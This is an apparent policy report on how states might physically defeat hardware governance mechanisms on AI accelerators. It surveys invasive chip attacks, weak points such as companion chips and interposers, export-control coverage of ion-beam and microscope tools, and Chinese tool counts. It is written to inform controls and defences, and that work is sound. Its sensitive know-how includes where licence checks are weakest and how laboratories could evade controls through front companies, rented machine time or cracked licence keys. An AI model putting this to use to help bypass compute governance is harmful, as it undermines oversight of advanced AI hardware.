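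The RP2350 stores eight copies of its "no debugging" rule in permanent memory, so that a few damaged bits cannot change it. The weak point was an ordinary register that can override the rule. A governed chip could have the same flaw if it stored its licence rule carefully but passed the result of the check through one unprotected bit. A change to the register lasts only until the processor fully resets. Someone running thousands of accelerators without a licence would have to bring each one back to the laser after every such reset, so the method suits stealing keys better than escaping licences.

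| Year and source | Target | Process node | Tools | Time and money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s, Anderson | Pay-TV smartcards | Not given | Needle probing stations, available second-hand | Not given | Forged cards on the black market |
| 2010, Redmond Magazine | Infineon SLE66PE security chip | Under 200 nm | Ion-beam workstation, electron and optical microscopes; ages not given | Six months and about $200,000, then 6–7 hours a chip | Almost all code read |
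| 2017, Tajik and colleagues | Programmable chip | 28 nm | Optical debugging microscope; age not given | Under 10 working days; cost not given | Decrypted design read |
| 2018, Lohrke and colleagues | Xilinx programmable chip | 20 nm | Hamamatsu Phemos-1000 | 7 hours, then under 15 minutes a key; cost not given | Key read, chip unharmed |
| 2024, Deric and colleagues | AMD programmable chip | 16 nm dies on a 65 nm interposer | Hamamatsu PHEMOS-X, a newer model | A couple of hours to find the circuits; cost not given | The team's own test signals read |
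| 2025, Zonenberg and colleagues | RP2350 microcontroller | 40 nm | FEI Strata 235 dual-beam tool, a model from the early 2000s | 3 days, then a day of preparation and a few machine hours at about $200 an hour | Stored data read, chip destroyed |
| 2026, Plin | RP2350, revised version | 40 nm | Infrared camera and laser | About 55 hours of imaging; $250,000 setup | Test secret read, chip still running |

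None of these attacks clearly needed the newest ion-beam machine, and the 2025 one did not. But newer instruments have sometimes made new attacks possible. Anderson describes how three researchers found a way in 2016 to read a chip's flash memory directly with the latest scanning electron microscopes, getting perhaps half a dozen bits wrong in a typical smartcard's 256K. This requires detecting a few hundred electrons in each cell, which better microscopes and careful preparation made practical.

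### From 40 nanometres to 5

Searches up to December 2026 found no published invasive attack on a chip made at 5 nm or below, the range that matters for current AI accelerators. The claims below about such chips are therefore inferences from coarser chips and from how manufacturers use the same tools.

Cutting and joining wires is much harder on 5 nm chips, where the densest wires repeat about every 30 nanometres, roughly a quarter of the spacing on a 40 nm chip like the RP2350. Anderson says an ion beam has a useful resolution of under 10 nanometres but can place new metal or insulator only to within a few tens of nanometres. An operator might therefore cut one of the densest wires cleanly, but would have trouble adding a connection without touching the neighbouring wire. Holes also tend to widen with depth. An old machine with a worn or unstable beam would be at a greater disadvantage here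 than on the RP2350.

An attacker also has more to search in an accelerator, where a small licence check is hard to find among tens of billions of transistors. A smartcard has only around 100,000 gates. Anderson gives the example of the PlayStation 2, released in 2000, in which Sony used a cryptographic check between the console's graphics chip and its accessories. Rival accessory makers needed several years and millions of dollars to catch up. A state would have to do such work only once, so the main effect would be a delay rather than a higher cost per chip.

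Optical methods are limited by the size of the laser spot, which on a 5 nm chip mixes one transistor's signal with its neighbours'. Coarse spots have not stopped attackers so far. Anderson notes that researchers could still trigger faults in 28 nm silicon with a spot about a micrometre wide. But precise aiming gets harder with each chip generation, and this will hinder attackers who must change one bit without disturbing its neighbours sooner than those who only need to read a repeated signal.

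The next obstacle is power wiring on the back of the chip. Chips have traditionally carried all their wires on the front, but Intel's 18A process moves the power wires to the back, and TSMC has designed its A16 process to do the same. Metal there blocks infrared light, and an ion beam has to get through it without cutting off power to the circuits beneath. Current accelerators on 5 nm and 3 nm processes do not have this feature, so it will protect only later ones.

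Chipmakers face the same difficulties when they look for faults in their own products, and they pay toolmakers to overcome them. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) lists circuit editing from the back of the chip among the industry's uses of ion beams. The leading process node shrank from 22 nm in 2012 to 3 nm between 2022 and 2024. An attacker who has to edit the finest layers needs tools close to those TSMC's or Nvidia's own engineers use, which is probably the best argument for controlling them. An instrument from the early 2000s would either fail or ruin too many chips.

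### Easier targets on the same product

An attacker does not have to work on a chip's finest layers if the secret or the check is in a coarser part. In the Xilinx chip, each cell of the key memory measured about 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, while Lohrke and colleagues had expected about 0.3 by 0.3 for a 20 nm process. They suggest that designers choose large cells for reliability and long battery life. They calculated that if key cells stay this large relative to the process, a lens already on sale, with about four times the resolution, would make the attack work down to 5 nm. This extrapolates from one chip, and the assumption would not hold if a designer used smaller cells.

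The wires between dies are another coarse target. Most data-centre accelerators connect their processor to stacks of memory through an interposer, much like the chip that Deric and colleagues probed. Because the wires are long, the transistors that drive them have to be large, and these transistors won't shrink in step with the logic. Monitoring the wires for signs of probing did not help much, because the laser slowed a signal by less than a trillionth of a second, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of ordinary temperature changes. A better defence is to scramble the data with fresh random numbers each time, because the attack has to average many repetitions of the same signal.

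Heat would make the attack harder on a real accelerator. Without its cooler, the AMD chip ran almost 40 degrees hotter even when idle. An accelerator like Nvidia's H100 can draw 700 watts under load, so the attacker would have to keep most of the chip idle or build a cooler that leaves its back visible.

The easiest target may be a chip other than the AI chip. The design by Petrie and colleagues relies on a second processor beside the AI chip, and server boards often carry a small controller that checks firmware at start-up. Designers tend to make such parts on older processes to save money. If a governed accelerator were controlled by a 40 nm companion chip, the RP2350 results would apply almost directly, and an attacker would not need the most advanced tools. Putting the check inside the accelerator would prevent this attack. So would having the accelerator accept only encrypted and authenticated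 messages from its companion, provided the keys at the companion's end are safe.

Zonenberg and colleagues think that the physics behind their attack applies to antifuse memories from many foundries and process nodes. They advise designers to give each device its own key and to encrypt the stored data with a circuit spread among millions of ordinary gates, so that an attacker has to find it first. In their slides, they also suggest scattering a key over the whole memory so that reading it would take an ion-beam edit on nearly all of 2,048 lines. Petrie's scattered security blocks use the same idea.

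These easier targets are more useful for stealing keys than for running chips without a licence, which requires permanently altering each chip. Little has been published about such alterations. Press accounts of Tarnovsky's work omit how many of his chips survived, and a survival rate for cheap smartcards would not apply to a large accelerator anyway, so the success rate in the cost formula is still a guess.

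### Attacks on the board

In 2025, researchers published attacks on the protected memory of servers. The attacks used cheap electronics connected between the processor and its memory, and no failure-analysis tools. Export controls on microscopes and ion beams would not have slowed this work, so they can offer only limited protection to a governed chip with the same weakness.

Circuit boards are much easier to attack than chips. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor reviewed more than fifty board attacks in *SoK*. They point out that the features an attacker has to manipulate on a board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those on a chip, and that the signals are easier to understand. Microsoft's engineers likewise treated every exposed pin on the Xbox One's board as a way in, but did not worry about attacks on the silicon because those would cost more than several video games.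 Harrison et al. conclude that careful encryption and authentication can prevent most board attacks. They argue for these protections even against a state, because the attacker would then have to attack the chip instead.

### Missing cases

State laboratories do not publish their attacks, so the published ones come mostly from academics, consultants and students, often working on rented machines with little money. Their costs are an upper limit on what a state would pay to break the same chips, since a well-equipped laboratory could do the work at least as easily.

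The choice of targets, however, may make published attacks look easier than attacks on AI accelerators would be. Zonenberg and colleagues picked the RP2350 because it was cheap, came without a confidentiality agreement and let them write their own test patterns into the memory. The optical attacks used programmable chips, which offer the same convenience. Nobody sells AI accelerators on those terms. Security consultancies such as IOActive also have a commercial interest in showing that chips can be broken.

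Failed attempts mostly go unreported, so the published record makes attacks look more reliable than they are. A footnote in the RP2350 paper reports that a common way of preparing the sample turned every memory cell to "1", erasing the data. Anderson's chapter describes a larger failure. From 2000 to 2005, he and his students, a capable university team, put a lot of effort into the IBM 4758, a security module for banks that wraps its processor in a tamper-sensing membrane. They found flaws in its software interface but never worked out how to attack the hardware. The 4758 is much older and simpler than an AI server, but its membrane resembles the enclosures that Petrie and Aarne propose.

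A more recent example is Raspberry Pi's second challenge, which opened on 29 July 2025. On 2 September 2026 the organisers confirmed that nobody had yet sent in a winning entry, according to *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026). The paper is an account by participants who attacked the chip through its side channels, unintended signals such as power use that can reveal a key. They complain that one of the two winning conditions was unclear, which may have put some people off. Thirteen months without a winner is modest evidence that the chip's defences against side-channel attacks work, but it shows very little about what a laboratory with an ion beam could do.

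## What the export rules already cover

American law lets makers sell most of the instruments in those published attacks to an ordinary Chinese customer without a licence. The clearest exception is a type of scanning electron microscope that can photograph an entire chip, which the United States, Britain and the European Union have all put on their control lists since 2024. The United States did so to stop rivals from copying chip designs. The ion-beam machines and laser probers that an attacker would use to alter a chip, or to read it while it runs, are controlled much more loosely.

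### The control on chip-mapping microscopes

On 6 September 2024 the United States created a new entry, ECCN 3B903, for SEMs designed to image semiconductor devices or integrated circuits. It covers only machines that meet all seven of the conditions in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026), the government's online copy of the list:

- The stage that carries the sample moves to its position with an accuracy better than 30 nanometres.
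- The machine measures the stage's position by laser interferometry, which uses the wavelength of light as a ruler.
- It calibrates positions inside each image against the same kind of laser measurement.
- It can collect and store images of more than 200 million pixels.
- Neighbouring images overlap by less than 5% in both directions.
- The stitching overlap between them is less than 50 nanometres.
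- The accelerating voltage, which sets the energy of the electrons, is more than 21 kilovolts.

A note to the entry confirms that it includes equipment for "chip design recovery", which means reconstructing a design from a finished chip. Another note excludes machines that load the standard wafer carriers chip factories use on their production lines.

In *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, said that a specialised SEM can be used to reverse engineer chips and that the control protects innovation in the United States and other supplier countries. The bureau was concerned about copying and did not cite tampering with chips as a reason for the entry.

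The same rule created ECCN 3D907 for the software that turns the photographs into a design. The entry covers programs that extract layout data from SEM images, align one layer of the chip with the next, and produce either a complete multi-layer layout or a netlist, which is a list of the circuit's components and connections. This entry is harder to enforce because a state laboratory could write its own program, and American export rules generally do not apply to openly published software.

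An exporter needs a licence to send a 3B903 microscope or 3D907 software to any country, unless an exception applies. Officials apply a presumption of denial to China, Russia and other countries of concern, and a presumption of approval to close partners. They judge the remaining countries case by case, according to the risk that the export would add to the military potential of a country of concern. An American maker also needs a licence before it shares the technology for developing or producing these microscopes with a Chinese citizen, even inside the United States, unless that person already worked there and had access when the rule took effect.

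### How allies matched it

The main exception covers countries that have adopted equivalent controls, so a microscope shipped to Germany cannot simply go on to China. For both 3B903 and 3D907, the exception first covered Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. Denmark, Finland and Japan joined on 17 September 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). The United States, Germany and Japan, three of the countries where the main makers are based, therefore had matching controls within two weeks. The Czech Republic, where Tescan is based, was not on the list.

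Britain acted before the United States. Its entry, originally numbered PL9013, has the same seven conditions and two notes, and a matching clause on layout-extraction software. *NTE 2025/30 Export Controls*, a bulletin from the British trade consultancy Strong & Herd, traces PL9013 to an official notice of 12 March 2024 and reports that the government was renumbering the microscope entry as 3B503. The change was due to take effect on 16 December 2025, according to Mondaq, a legal news service.

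The European Union adopted its version, Delegated Regulation 2025/2003, in September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821*. It also uses the number 3B503. University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* gives 15 November 2025 as the date it came into force. EU regulations bind every member state, so the control now covers the Czech Republic too.

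Governments normally agree on such entries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that decides by consensus and includes Russia. The United States and its partners instead wrote near-identical national rules. Even so, about 20 months passed between the British notice and the EU regulation. A new control on ion-beam machines would probably need a similar effort and would meet more resistance if more customers depended on the machines.

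### Mapping a whole chip and editing one wire

The seven conditions describe a machine that photographs a large chip as thousands of tiles and locates each tile precisely. Nvidia's H100 measures about 814 square millimetres. At 5 nanometres per pixel, a 200-megapixel image covers a square about 71 micrometres wide, so one layer of the chip takes roughly 163,000 images, and a dozen layers take about two million. The laser-measured stage is valuable because, on a 5 nm chip, misplacing a tile by about 30 nanometres would make a wire appear to continue into its neighbour in the next tile.

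An attacker on governed chips, though, pays for the map only once. Suppose the microscope records 100 million pixels a second. Scanning twelve layers would then take about 1,090 hours, or 45 days of continuous work, and cost about $270,000 at the worked example's rate of $250 an hour. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is $2.70 each. A machine ten times slower would need 15 months and $2.7 million, or $27 a chip, and ten such machines would finish in 45 days. Denying a state the best mapping microscope would therefore delay it by some months and add very little to its cost per chip.

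The attacker may not need the whole map either. If an infrared camera first narrows the search, as Plin's did on the RP2350, the area left to image might be a square 100 micrometres wide. At the same resolution, 16 images of 25 megapixels each would cover it, and an ordinary laboratory SEM can take those in an afternoon. The entry covers only machines that meet all seven conditions, so a maker can also sell a good microscope without the laser-measured stage and leave the customer to align the images in software. Software alignment is slower and more error-prone, especially where the circuit pattern repeats.

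None of the seven conditions concerns cutting, depositing material, or reading a live signal. The SEM in a dual-beam tool could fall under 3B903 if it met all of them, but machines built to cut small areas have little use for 200-megapixel mosaics. The one strong control in this field therefore affects the one-time cost but not the per-chip cost.

### Ion beams and laser probers

Entry 3B992 of the American list, which covers equipment for inspecting or testing electronic components, includes computer-controlled focused ion beam (FIB) systems specially designed for making, repairing, analysing and testing masks or semiconductor devices. A machine qualifies if its position feedback is accurate to 1 micrometre or finer, or if the electronics that steer the beam have more than 12 bits of precision (4,096 steps). The entry covers circuit-edit FIBs and probably dual-beam tools sold for chip work.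 A dual-beam tool sold for general materials research may not count as specially designed for semiconductors.

Those thresholds are far too loose to separate old machines from new ones. The old FEI Strata 235 that Zonenberg and colleagues used almost certainly passes both, and so does a machine that can edit 5 nm chips.

Entry 3B992 also covers laser systems that probe switched-on chips without touching them, if the systems have one of three features, such as fixtures for testing a chip's electrical performance. That description fits the kind of optical prober Deric and colleagues used. It does not seem to include cameras that only collect the faint light from switching transistors, because they do not send out a beam.

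| Instrument | Entry on the US list | Licence needed for an ordinary buyer in China |
|---|---|---|
| SEM meeting all seven mapping conditions | 3B903 | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| General-purpose SEM | Notes exclude it from 3B992's imaging and probing entries | No |
| Circuit-edit FIB | 3B992 | No |
| Dual-beam tool | 3B992 if specially designed for chip or mask work | No |
| Laser prober for working chips | 3B992 | No |
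| Infrared emission camera | No entry that clearly describes it | No |

The last column follows from the reason for control. The United States controls 3B992 only on anti-terrorism grounds, which in practice means a licence is required for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, but not for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security reserves numbers ending in 990 to 999 for controls that the United States imposes alone, so a German or Japanese maker of FIBs does not automatically face a matching control at home.

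An American maker needs a licence to sell a FIB to some Chinese buyers, including organisations on the Entity List, factories that make advanced chips and, since 2020, military end users. A state laboratory set up to defeat governed chips could easily belong to one of these groups, so a maker that knows its customer is such a laboratory may already need a licence. But the maker may not know who its customer is, and the laboratory can buy elsewhere.

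### Tools made outside the United States

In December 2024 the Commerce Department tried to stop certain buyers from getting equipment from other countries. It marked a group of Entity List organisations with a "Footnote 5" because of their part in China's effort to make advanced chips. A foreign direct product rule then extended American jurisdiction to foreign-made equipment bound for them, with compliance required from 31 December. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), this equipment includes everything in 3B903 and 3B992, which covers mapping microscopes, FIBs and laser probers.

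Almost any modern instrument has the necessary connection to the United States. A foreign-made machine falls under the rule if it contains a chip made with certain American technology or tools. The bureau tells exporters to presume that a machine with even one integrated circuit qualifies, and an electron microscope contains hundreds.

Exemptions remove much of this reach. The rule exempts equipment in 3B903 and 3B992 when a company ships it from a listed allied country, such as Germany, Japan or the Czech Republic. Hitachi High-Tech needs no American licence to send an ion-beam machine from Japan to a Footnote 5 company, but a distributor headquartered in Singapore needs one to send the same machine from Singapore. The rule was written to leave allies room to impose their own controls, but they have mostly not done so for FIBs.

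Officials may still grant a licence where the rule applies. They review an application case by case if a foreign-made machine that needs no American licence would do the same job, unless the buyer's entry on the list specifies something stricter. Several companies in allied countries make FIBs, so an applicant could often point to such a machine.

A companion rule issued at the same time covers shipments to all of China, not just to named companies, but only for specified chipmaking equipment and instruments for inspecting extreme ultraviolet lithography masks. It does not cover 3B903 or 3B992. On 12 August 2026, the American list still controlled FIBs and laser probers under 3B992 for anti-terrorism reasons only, and searches up to December 2026 found no later rule specific to them. The EU revised its list again on 19 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from a German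 trade-software company, reports additions to 3B501, the entry for chipmaking equipment.

### Writing a technical threshold for ion beams

The most direct next step would be to give circuit-edit FIBs an entry like 3B903, with a worldwide licence requirement. The list already sets measurable limits for beams. It controls mask-making machines, including those that use ion beams, if the spot is smaller than 65 nanometres and the image placement is accurate to better than 17 nanometres. It also controls some wafer-inspection tools with an electron-beam resolution of 1.65 nanometres or better. A drafter could combine a spot size with two features that matter for editing, a gas supply for depositing metal and infrared imaging for finding a target through the back of the silicon.

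Such an entry would cover new machines regardless of the buyer, but choosing the thresholds would be difficult. A threshold near 10 nanometres would cover most good machines on the market, including those used in university and materials laboratories. A much tighter one would exempt those laboratories, but it would also exempt machines that an attacker could use on upper wiring layers, interposers and companion chips.

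A maker could evade the control by specifying a machine to fall just short of one condition, and the customer could add the gas system or a better stage later. The drafter could require licenses for such upgrades too, but would have to list each of them.

### Banning use against governed chips

A government could instead write an end-use control for any instrument intended for defeating a hardware-enabled mechanism. This is the only design that would target the attack directly. It would cover acid baths, polishing machines, used microscopes and tools that nobody had thought to list, without affecting materials laboratories that have no interest in AI chips.

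The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in November. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries of concern. If a data centre starts to serve such companies after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator must then get a licence.

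The same principle could apply to a focused ion beam (FIB) machine, since American rules already treat a change of use or user within a country as a transfer that may need a licence. If a Chinese university resold its FIB to a state laboratory, that would be a transfer. It is much less clear whether renting the laboratory an afternoon on the machine would also count.

This design would be weaker for microscopes than for data centres. A data centre has customers, contracts and a volume of computation that an exporter can ask about and an inspector can check. A FIB records which jobs it ran, but the owner controls the records, and an observer outside the building can't tell an accelerator under the beam from any other chip. A buyer could evade the rule just by saying the tool was for failure analysis.

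The drafter would also have to exempt legitimate research. Zonenberg and colleagues found a weakness that designers of governed chips need to know about, and the testing laboratory that Commerce might hire to estimate the cost of attacks would be doing what the rule forbade. The ban's added value would be mostly legal. Prosecutors could charge an offence if investigators later found the evidence, and makers would have a reason to question an order for equipment suited to working on opened accelerators.

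### Naming the buyers

Commerce could add suspected laboratories to the Entity List under a new footnote. That footnote could reuse the equipment list in the Footnote 5 rule, which already includes FIBs and laser probers. Other customers would need no licence. The gain might be small for American-made machines if the laboratory is already a listed or military buyer. The benefit would therefore come mainly from foreign-made machines, and only if the new rule dropped the exemption for allied countries or the allies listed the same laboratories.

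The government has to know which laboratory to list, and publishing the name alerts the laboratory. The laboratory could then use front companies, borrow machines, or send its chips to commercial failure-analysis firms that sell machine time by the hour. Officials could list those firms too, but that would cut off their ordinary customers. Listing would work best against a laboratory that needs its own machines for years, such as one with 100,000 chips to modify, and worst against one that needs a few days of access to copy a shared key.

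### Restricting parts, software and service

Only the fourth approach affects machines that buyers already have. FIBs wear out their ion sources and apertures and use up gases, but how much laboratories depend on the maker for support varies by maker and country.

The rules for support are uneven. Entry 3B992 covers specially designed parts and accessories for FIBs, and a related entry covers the technology for using the machines, but both are on the anti-terrorism tier, which does not include China. The mapping microscopes are strictly controlled, but 3B903 does not mention their parts, and the linked technology entry covers development and production, not operation or repair. The 2024 rule also kept limited licence exceptions for servicing, replacement parts, basic operating software and updates that fix errors. A state laboratory that lawfully bought a 3B903 microscope before September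 2024 might therefore still get it repaired.

Software is the easiest part to restrict. The December 2024 rule confirms that a software key, the code that unlocks a program or machine, has the same control status as what it unlocks. This includes keys that renew a software licence. If FIBs moved to a stricter entry, makers would need permission to renew expired keys for Chinese customers. They could also hold back the updates that let an old machine work on newer chips. Since October 2022, American citizens and residents have needed a government licence to support the making of advanced chips in China, and a government could extend that approach to engineers who maintain ion-beam machines.

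Laboratories could prepare by stockpiling parts, stripping one machine to repair another, hiring the maker's former engineers or breaking the software's licence check. A state laboratory that can defeat a governed chip could probably break the licence check without difficulty. Gases and mechanical parts have many possible suppliers, so the measure would depend on the few components that are hard to copy. It would also have to include Japanese and European makers from the start, because their engineers could otherwise service some of the machines that American companies had to abandon.

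## Who owns the tools and what they use them for

Limits on sales, parts or service matter more to a state with fifty suitable machines than to one with a thousand. Searches up to December 2026 found no official count of failure-analysis tools for China or the world. The estimates below are based on makers' statements, market research, customs values, university equipment pages and procurement notices. Several depend on assumed prices, so the true numbers could easily be half or twice the estimates.

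### How many machines there are

The firmest worldwide figure comes from the largest maker, Thermo Fisher Scientific. Its undated product page, *Focused ion beam scanning electron microscopy*, puts the company's installed dual-beam tools at more than 2,000. Thermo Fisher was already giving that figure in June 2024, so it is probably too low by now. FEI, the American maker that Thermo Fisher bought in 2016, had by then shipped 1,000 machines from its Helios line alone, which it launched in 2006. That is an average of at least 100 a year.

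Sales figures provide a rough check on the number of tools in use. The market-research seller GII puts worldwide sales of dual-beam tools at $583 million in 2024, and QYResearch's *FIB-SEMシステム* (2025) puts them at $626 million. If the average machine costs $1 million to $2 million, sales have grown by 5% a year, and a machine works for ten years, owners around the world would have between 2,400 and 5,100 dual-beam tools. That range is consistent with Thermo Fisher's 2,000 or more.

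Estimates for FIBs of all kinds are much less consistent. IMARC Group's *Focused Ion Beam Market Report* gives worldwide sales of $1.1 billion for 2024, while DIResearch gives $431 million for 2025, which is less than the other firms give for dual-beam tools alone. Subtracting dual-beam sales from total FIB sales to estimate the number of single-beam FIBs would therefore be meaningless.

China publishes more about its SEMs. Buyers there ordered 534 through tenders in 2025, for 1.8 billion yuan, according to 观研报告网's *中国扫描电子显微镜行业发展趋势分析与未来前景研究报告* (2026). This Chinese market-research summary treats dual-beam tools as a separate type. It puts 2024 demand at 547 SEMs and average growth since 2018 at 10.4% a year. If growth was steady, China acquired about 2,900 SEMs from 2018 to 2024 and about 3,400 from 2018 to 2025. These numbers may leave out SEMs that chip factories bought without a public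 tender.

GII forecasts that sales of dual-beam tools in China will grow 3.9% a year to $124 million in 2030. That implies sales of about $99 million in 2024, or 17% of the world market. Under the same assumptions about price and working life, China would have between 400 and 850 of these tools. If China also bought 17% of the world's SEMs, the world would have bought about 26,000 SEMs in ten years. If China's share was twice as large, the world total would be about 13,000.

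Customs data suggest that China may have more dual-beam tools than GII's figures imply. The relevant customs heading covers all non-optical microscopes, including transmission electron microscopes. A trade table titled *China* shows Chinese imports under this heading rising from $369 million in 2015 to $797 million in 2019. For 2022, the trade-data site OEC gives $762 million, and the Mexican economy ministry's *Microscopes other than Optical Microscopes; Diffraction Apparatus* gives $831 million. Both rank China as the world's largest importer. If a quarter of OEC's total went on dual-beam tools, China was spending about twice what GII's figures imply, and it could have as many as 1,700 of them.

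TradeInt's *China Import Data for Electron Microscopes Under HS Code 9012* (2026) gives a far higher import figure, $2.05 billion for 2025. Its example companies include one Indonesian and one Turkish firm, so it is doubtful that the data cover only goods entering China.

Customs data also leave out some ion-beam machines. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a focused ion beam nanofabrication system from Germany* (2025) places a FIB with a built-in SEM under chipmaking machinery because its main function is to write patterns on wafers. Countries share the first six digits of customs codes, so Chinese officials may well classify such machines the same way.

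University equipment pages confirm that good machines are common. Westlake University in Hangzhou has three dual-beam tools, all bought between 2022 and 2024. Its *聚焦离子束扫描电子显微镜(FIB)* describes a Zeiss model, and its *聚焦离子束-电子束双束电镜-飞行时间二次离子质谱联用系统(FIB-SEM-TOF-SIMS)* and *聚焦等离子束-电子束双束电镜系统* describe two from Thermo Fisher. South China University of Technology's microscopy centre, 华南理工大学电子显微中心, offers two more for online booking. Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Hunan, Zhejiang and ShanghaiTech universities each list at least one ion-beam machine, bringing the total to at least ten at seven institutions. These pages are far from a complete survey, and they don't cover companies or military laboratories.

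China also has a national register of large research instruments. 国家科技基础条件平台中心's *国家重大科研基础设施和大型科研仪器开放共享政策制度和典型案例学习辅导三十问* (2021), an official guide, explains that a 2014 State Council policy requires institutions to share instruments bought with public money. A count of Chinese FIBs could start with that register, though the register would miss privately owned machines.

| Tools | Place | Estimate | Years of the data | Method |
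|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMs | World | 13,000–26,000 bought in ten years | 2024 | Chinese demand divided by an assumed share of 17–34% |
| SEMs | China | About 3,400 bought since 2018 | 2018–2025 | 观研报告网's yearly numbers and growth rate |
| Dual-beam tools | World | 2,400–5,100 | 2024 | Sales from GII and QYResearch divided by an assumed price |
| Dual-beam tools | China | 400–1,700 | 2022–2024 | GII's sales forecast, doubled for the upper end to allow for OEC's import value |
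| FIBs built for circuit edit | World and China | No count found | – | – |

### Machines that can edit the newest chips

The last row of the table matters most if older or simpler machines fail on chips made at 5 nm. SEMs do not count here because they only take pictures, but many ordinary dual-beam tools seem to qualify. The machine described in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Zeiss Auriga场发射电子束/聚焦离子束双束系统* has gases for depositing platinum and tungsten, which conduct, and silicon dioxide, which insulates. It also has a gas for faster or more selective etching, and its ion beam resolves 2.5 nm or better. On paper, the machine has everything an operator needs for a circuit edit.

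The resolution specification is misleading because it describes the sharpest image the beam can form, and the beam's cuts and deposits are coarser. Thermo Fisher Scientific sells dedicated circuit-edit machines as a separate product family, with special gas delivery and a wider choice of chemistries. A university's dual-beam tool could probably edit wide upper wires or a 40 nm companion chip, but would ruin many more chips when used on an accelerator's densest wiring.

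KBV Research's *全球聚焦離子束市場* lists failure analysis as the largest use of FIBs in 2024, at 27.5% of revenue. If KBV counts circuit edit as a separate use, as IMARC does, circuit edit must have a smaller share. Applying 27.5% to China's stock of dual-beam tools would then give a ceiling of 110 circuit-edit machines at the low estimate and 470 at the high one. The number suited to 5 nm could be a few dozen, since many of the machines in use are older or general-purpose models.

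A control on this group may become more effective with time. The stronger mechanisms envisaged in the Huizenga amendment may not become mandatory until around the end of 2030. If sales stopped in 2027, the best circuit-edit machines in China would be at least three years old by then, and the chips' features would be one or two generations finer. The older machines would still be good enough for the coarse parts.

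### What the owners do with them

Chip factories use dual-beam tools mainly to look inside faulty chips. An electrical test narrows a fault down to a small area. The operator then cuts a trench beside that area with the ion beam and photographs the exposed wall with the electron beam, looking for a gap in a wire or a particle that joins two wires. Engineers correct the manufacturing step that caused the defect, which raises the yield, the share of chips that work. FEI's thousandth Helios dual-beam tool went to a chipmaker for this kind of analysis on devices below 20 nm.

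Factories also use the machines for routine measurement. Thermo Fisher Scientific sells a model that automatically cuts into chips on the production line and measures their structures in three dimensions. The company says each new process node increases the number of samples that need analysis, so demand grows as chip features shrink. An export control on these machines would therefore slow Chinese chipmaking as well as attacks. Some officials would count the slower chipmaking as a benefit, since American policy already tries to slow the most advanced part of that industry.

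Another major use is preparing TEM samples, which have to be about 100 nanometres thick or less. The operator cuts two trenches with a thin wall between them, lifts the wall out on a fine needle and thins it further with the ion beam. Chip laboratories do this so often that Thermo Fisher Scientific sells software to automate it. Materials scientists use the same method for metals and ceramics.

Many owners have no connection with chips. Fujian University of Technology's purchasing specification, *聚焦离子束双束扫描电镜（FIB）技术参数*, specifies a dual-beam tool for work on ceramics, stainless steel, aluminium alloys and hard metals. *Applications of Focused Ion Beam-Scanning Electron Microscope in Research of Lithium-Ion Battery* (*双束电子显微镜在锂离子电池研究中的应用*) reviews the use of such machines to study battery materials. ShanghaiTech University's machine, described in its *冷冻聚焦离子束显微镜*, is for frozen biological samples.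 The Shanghai Environmental Monitoring Centre (上海市环境监测中心) set aside 1 million yuan for a small SEM to identify diatoms, the microscopic algae that it monitors in rivers and lakes.

Universities accounted for 58.6% of the money spent on SEMs in China's 2025 tenders, companies for 19.2% and research institutes for 13.0%, according to 观研报告网. A control on ordinary SEMs would therefore mostly affect people with no interest in governed chips. A control limited to circuit-edit machines would affect fewer people, mainly chip designers, chipmakers and the laboratories that serve them. This answers much of the objection that the tools are used everywhere, but it leaves the machines that can attack the coarser parts of an accelerator uncontrolled.

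### Why a licence application reveals little

Chip companies have used circuit edit for decades. Rambus, an American company that sells anti-tamper designs, believes most firms that have made a chip in the past 30 years have used it. Testing a design correction and disabling a tamper alarm take the same kind of edit, machine and gases. Rambus expects its most capable adversaries to be state-funded laboratories that repurpose failure-analysis equipment.

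Having opened Nvidia accelerators would not identify an attacker either. A company that repairs AI servers has good reason to stock them, and so does a Chinese chip designer studying a competitor's product. Both would employ failure-analysis engineers, who may have learned to use the machines on the same courses. A licensing officer sees a buyer's name, a model number and a stated purpose, and honest and dishonest fault-finding laboratories would fill in the form the same way.

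The size of an order is more informative. The 534 SEMs in the 2025 tenders went to 385 buyers, about 1.4 each. A little-known laboratory that ordered fifty circuit-edit machines would attract attention, although front companies could split up the order and a large chipmaker could place it without arousing suspicion. Even so, secretly collecting machines for a mass attack is harder than buying the one or two needed to find a weakness.

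A fault-finding laboratory edits a few samples of many designs, while a mass attacker would repeat one edit on thousands of identical chips. The tool maker's service engineers might notice the difference on a visit, but only after the buyer has the machine.

### Renting by the hour

China's sharing policy makes it easy to use a machine without owning it. Westlake University lets its own staff and students operate its newest dual-beam tool, and outsiders can send in samples. Tsinghua University's *Key Laboratories* describes the National Center for Electron Microscopy, which has a FIB and three SEMs, as open infrastructure. Taiwan also has a national platform for sharing semiconductor equipment, which offers access to a dual-beam tool described in National Tsing Hua University's *焦離子束電子束掃瞄式微結構製造系統 (FIB-SEM)*.

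Some centres have unused instrument time. ShanghaiTech University's *关于生物电镜平台设备收费标准调整事宜* announces price cuts because demand for its high-end biological microscopes has fallen. The price of 24 hours on one TEM fell from 13,000 to 6,500 yuan (roughly $900) for outside users. A TEM cannot do circuit edit, so the notice is only indirect evidence that FIBs are idle too.

An attacker who needs little machine time can rent the tools rather than buy them. The worked example allows 2,000 tool-hours for finding a weakness that all chips share, and an attacker could book 500 hours at each of four centres. A state laboratory faces little risk from its own country's universities, and could borrow their machines or send staff to work there.

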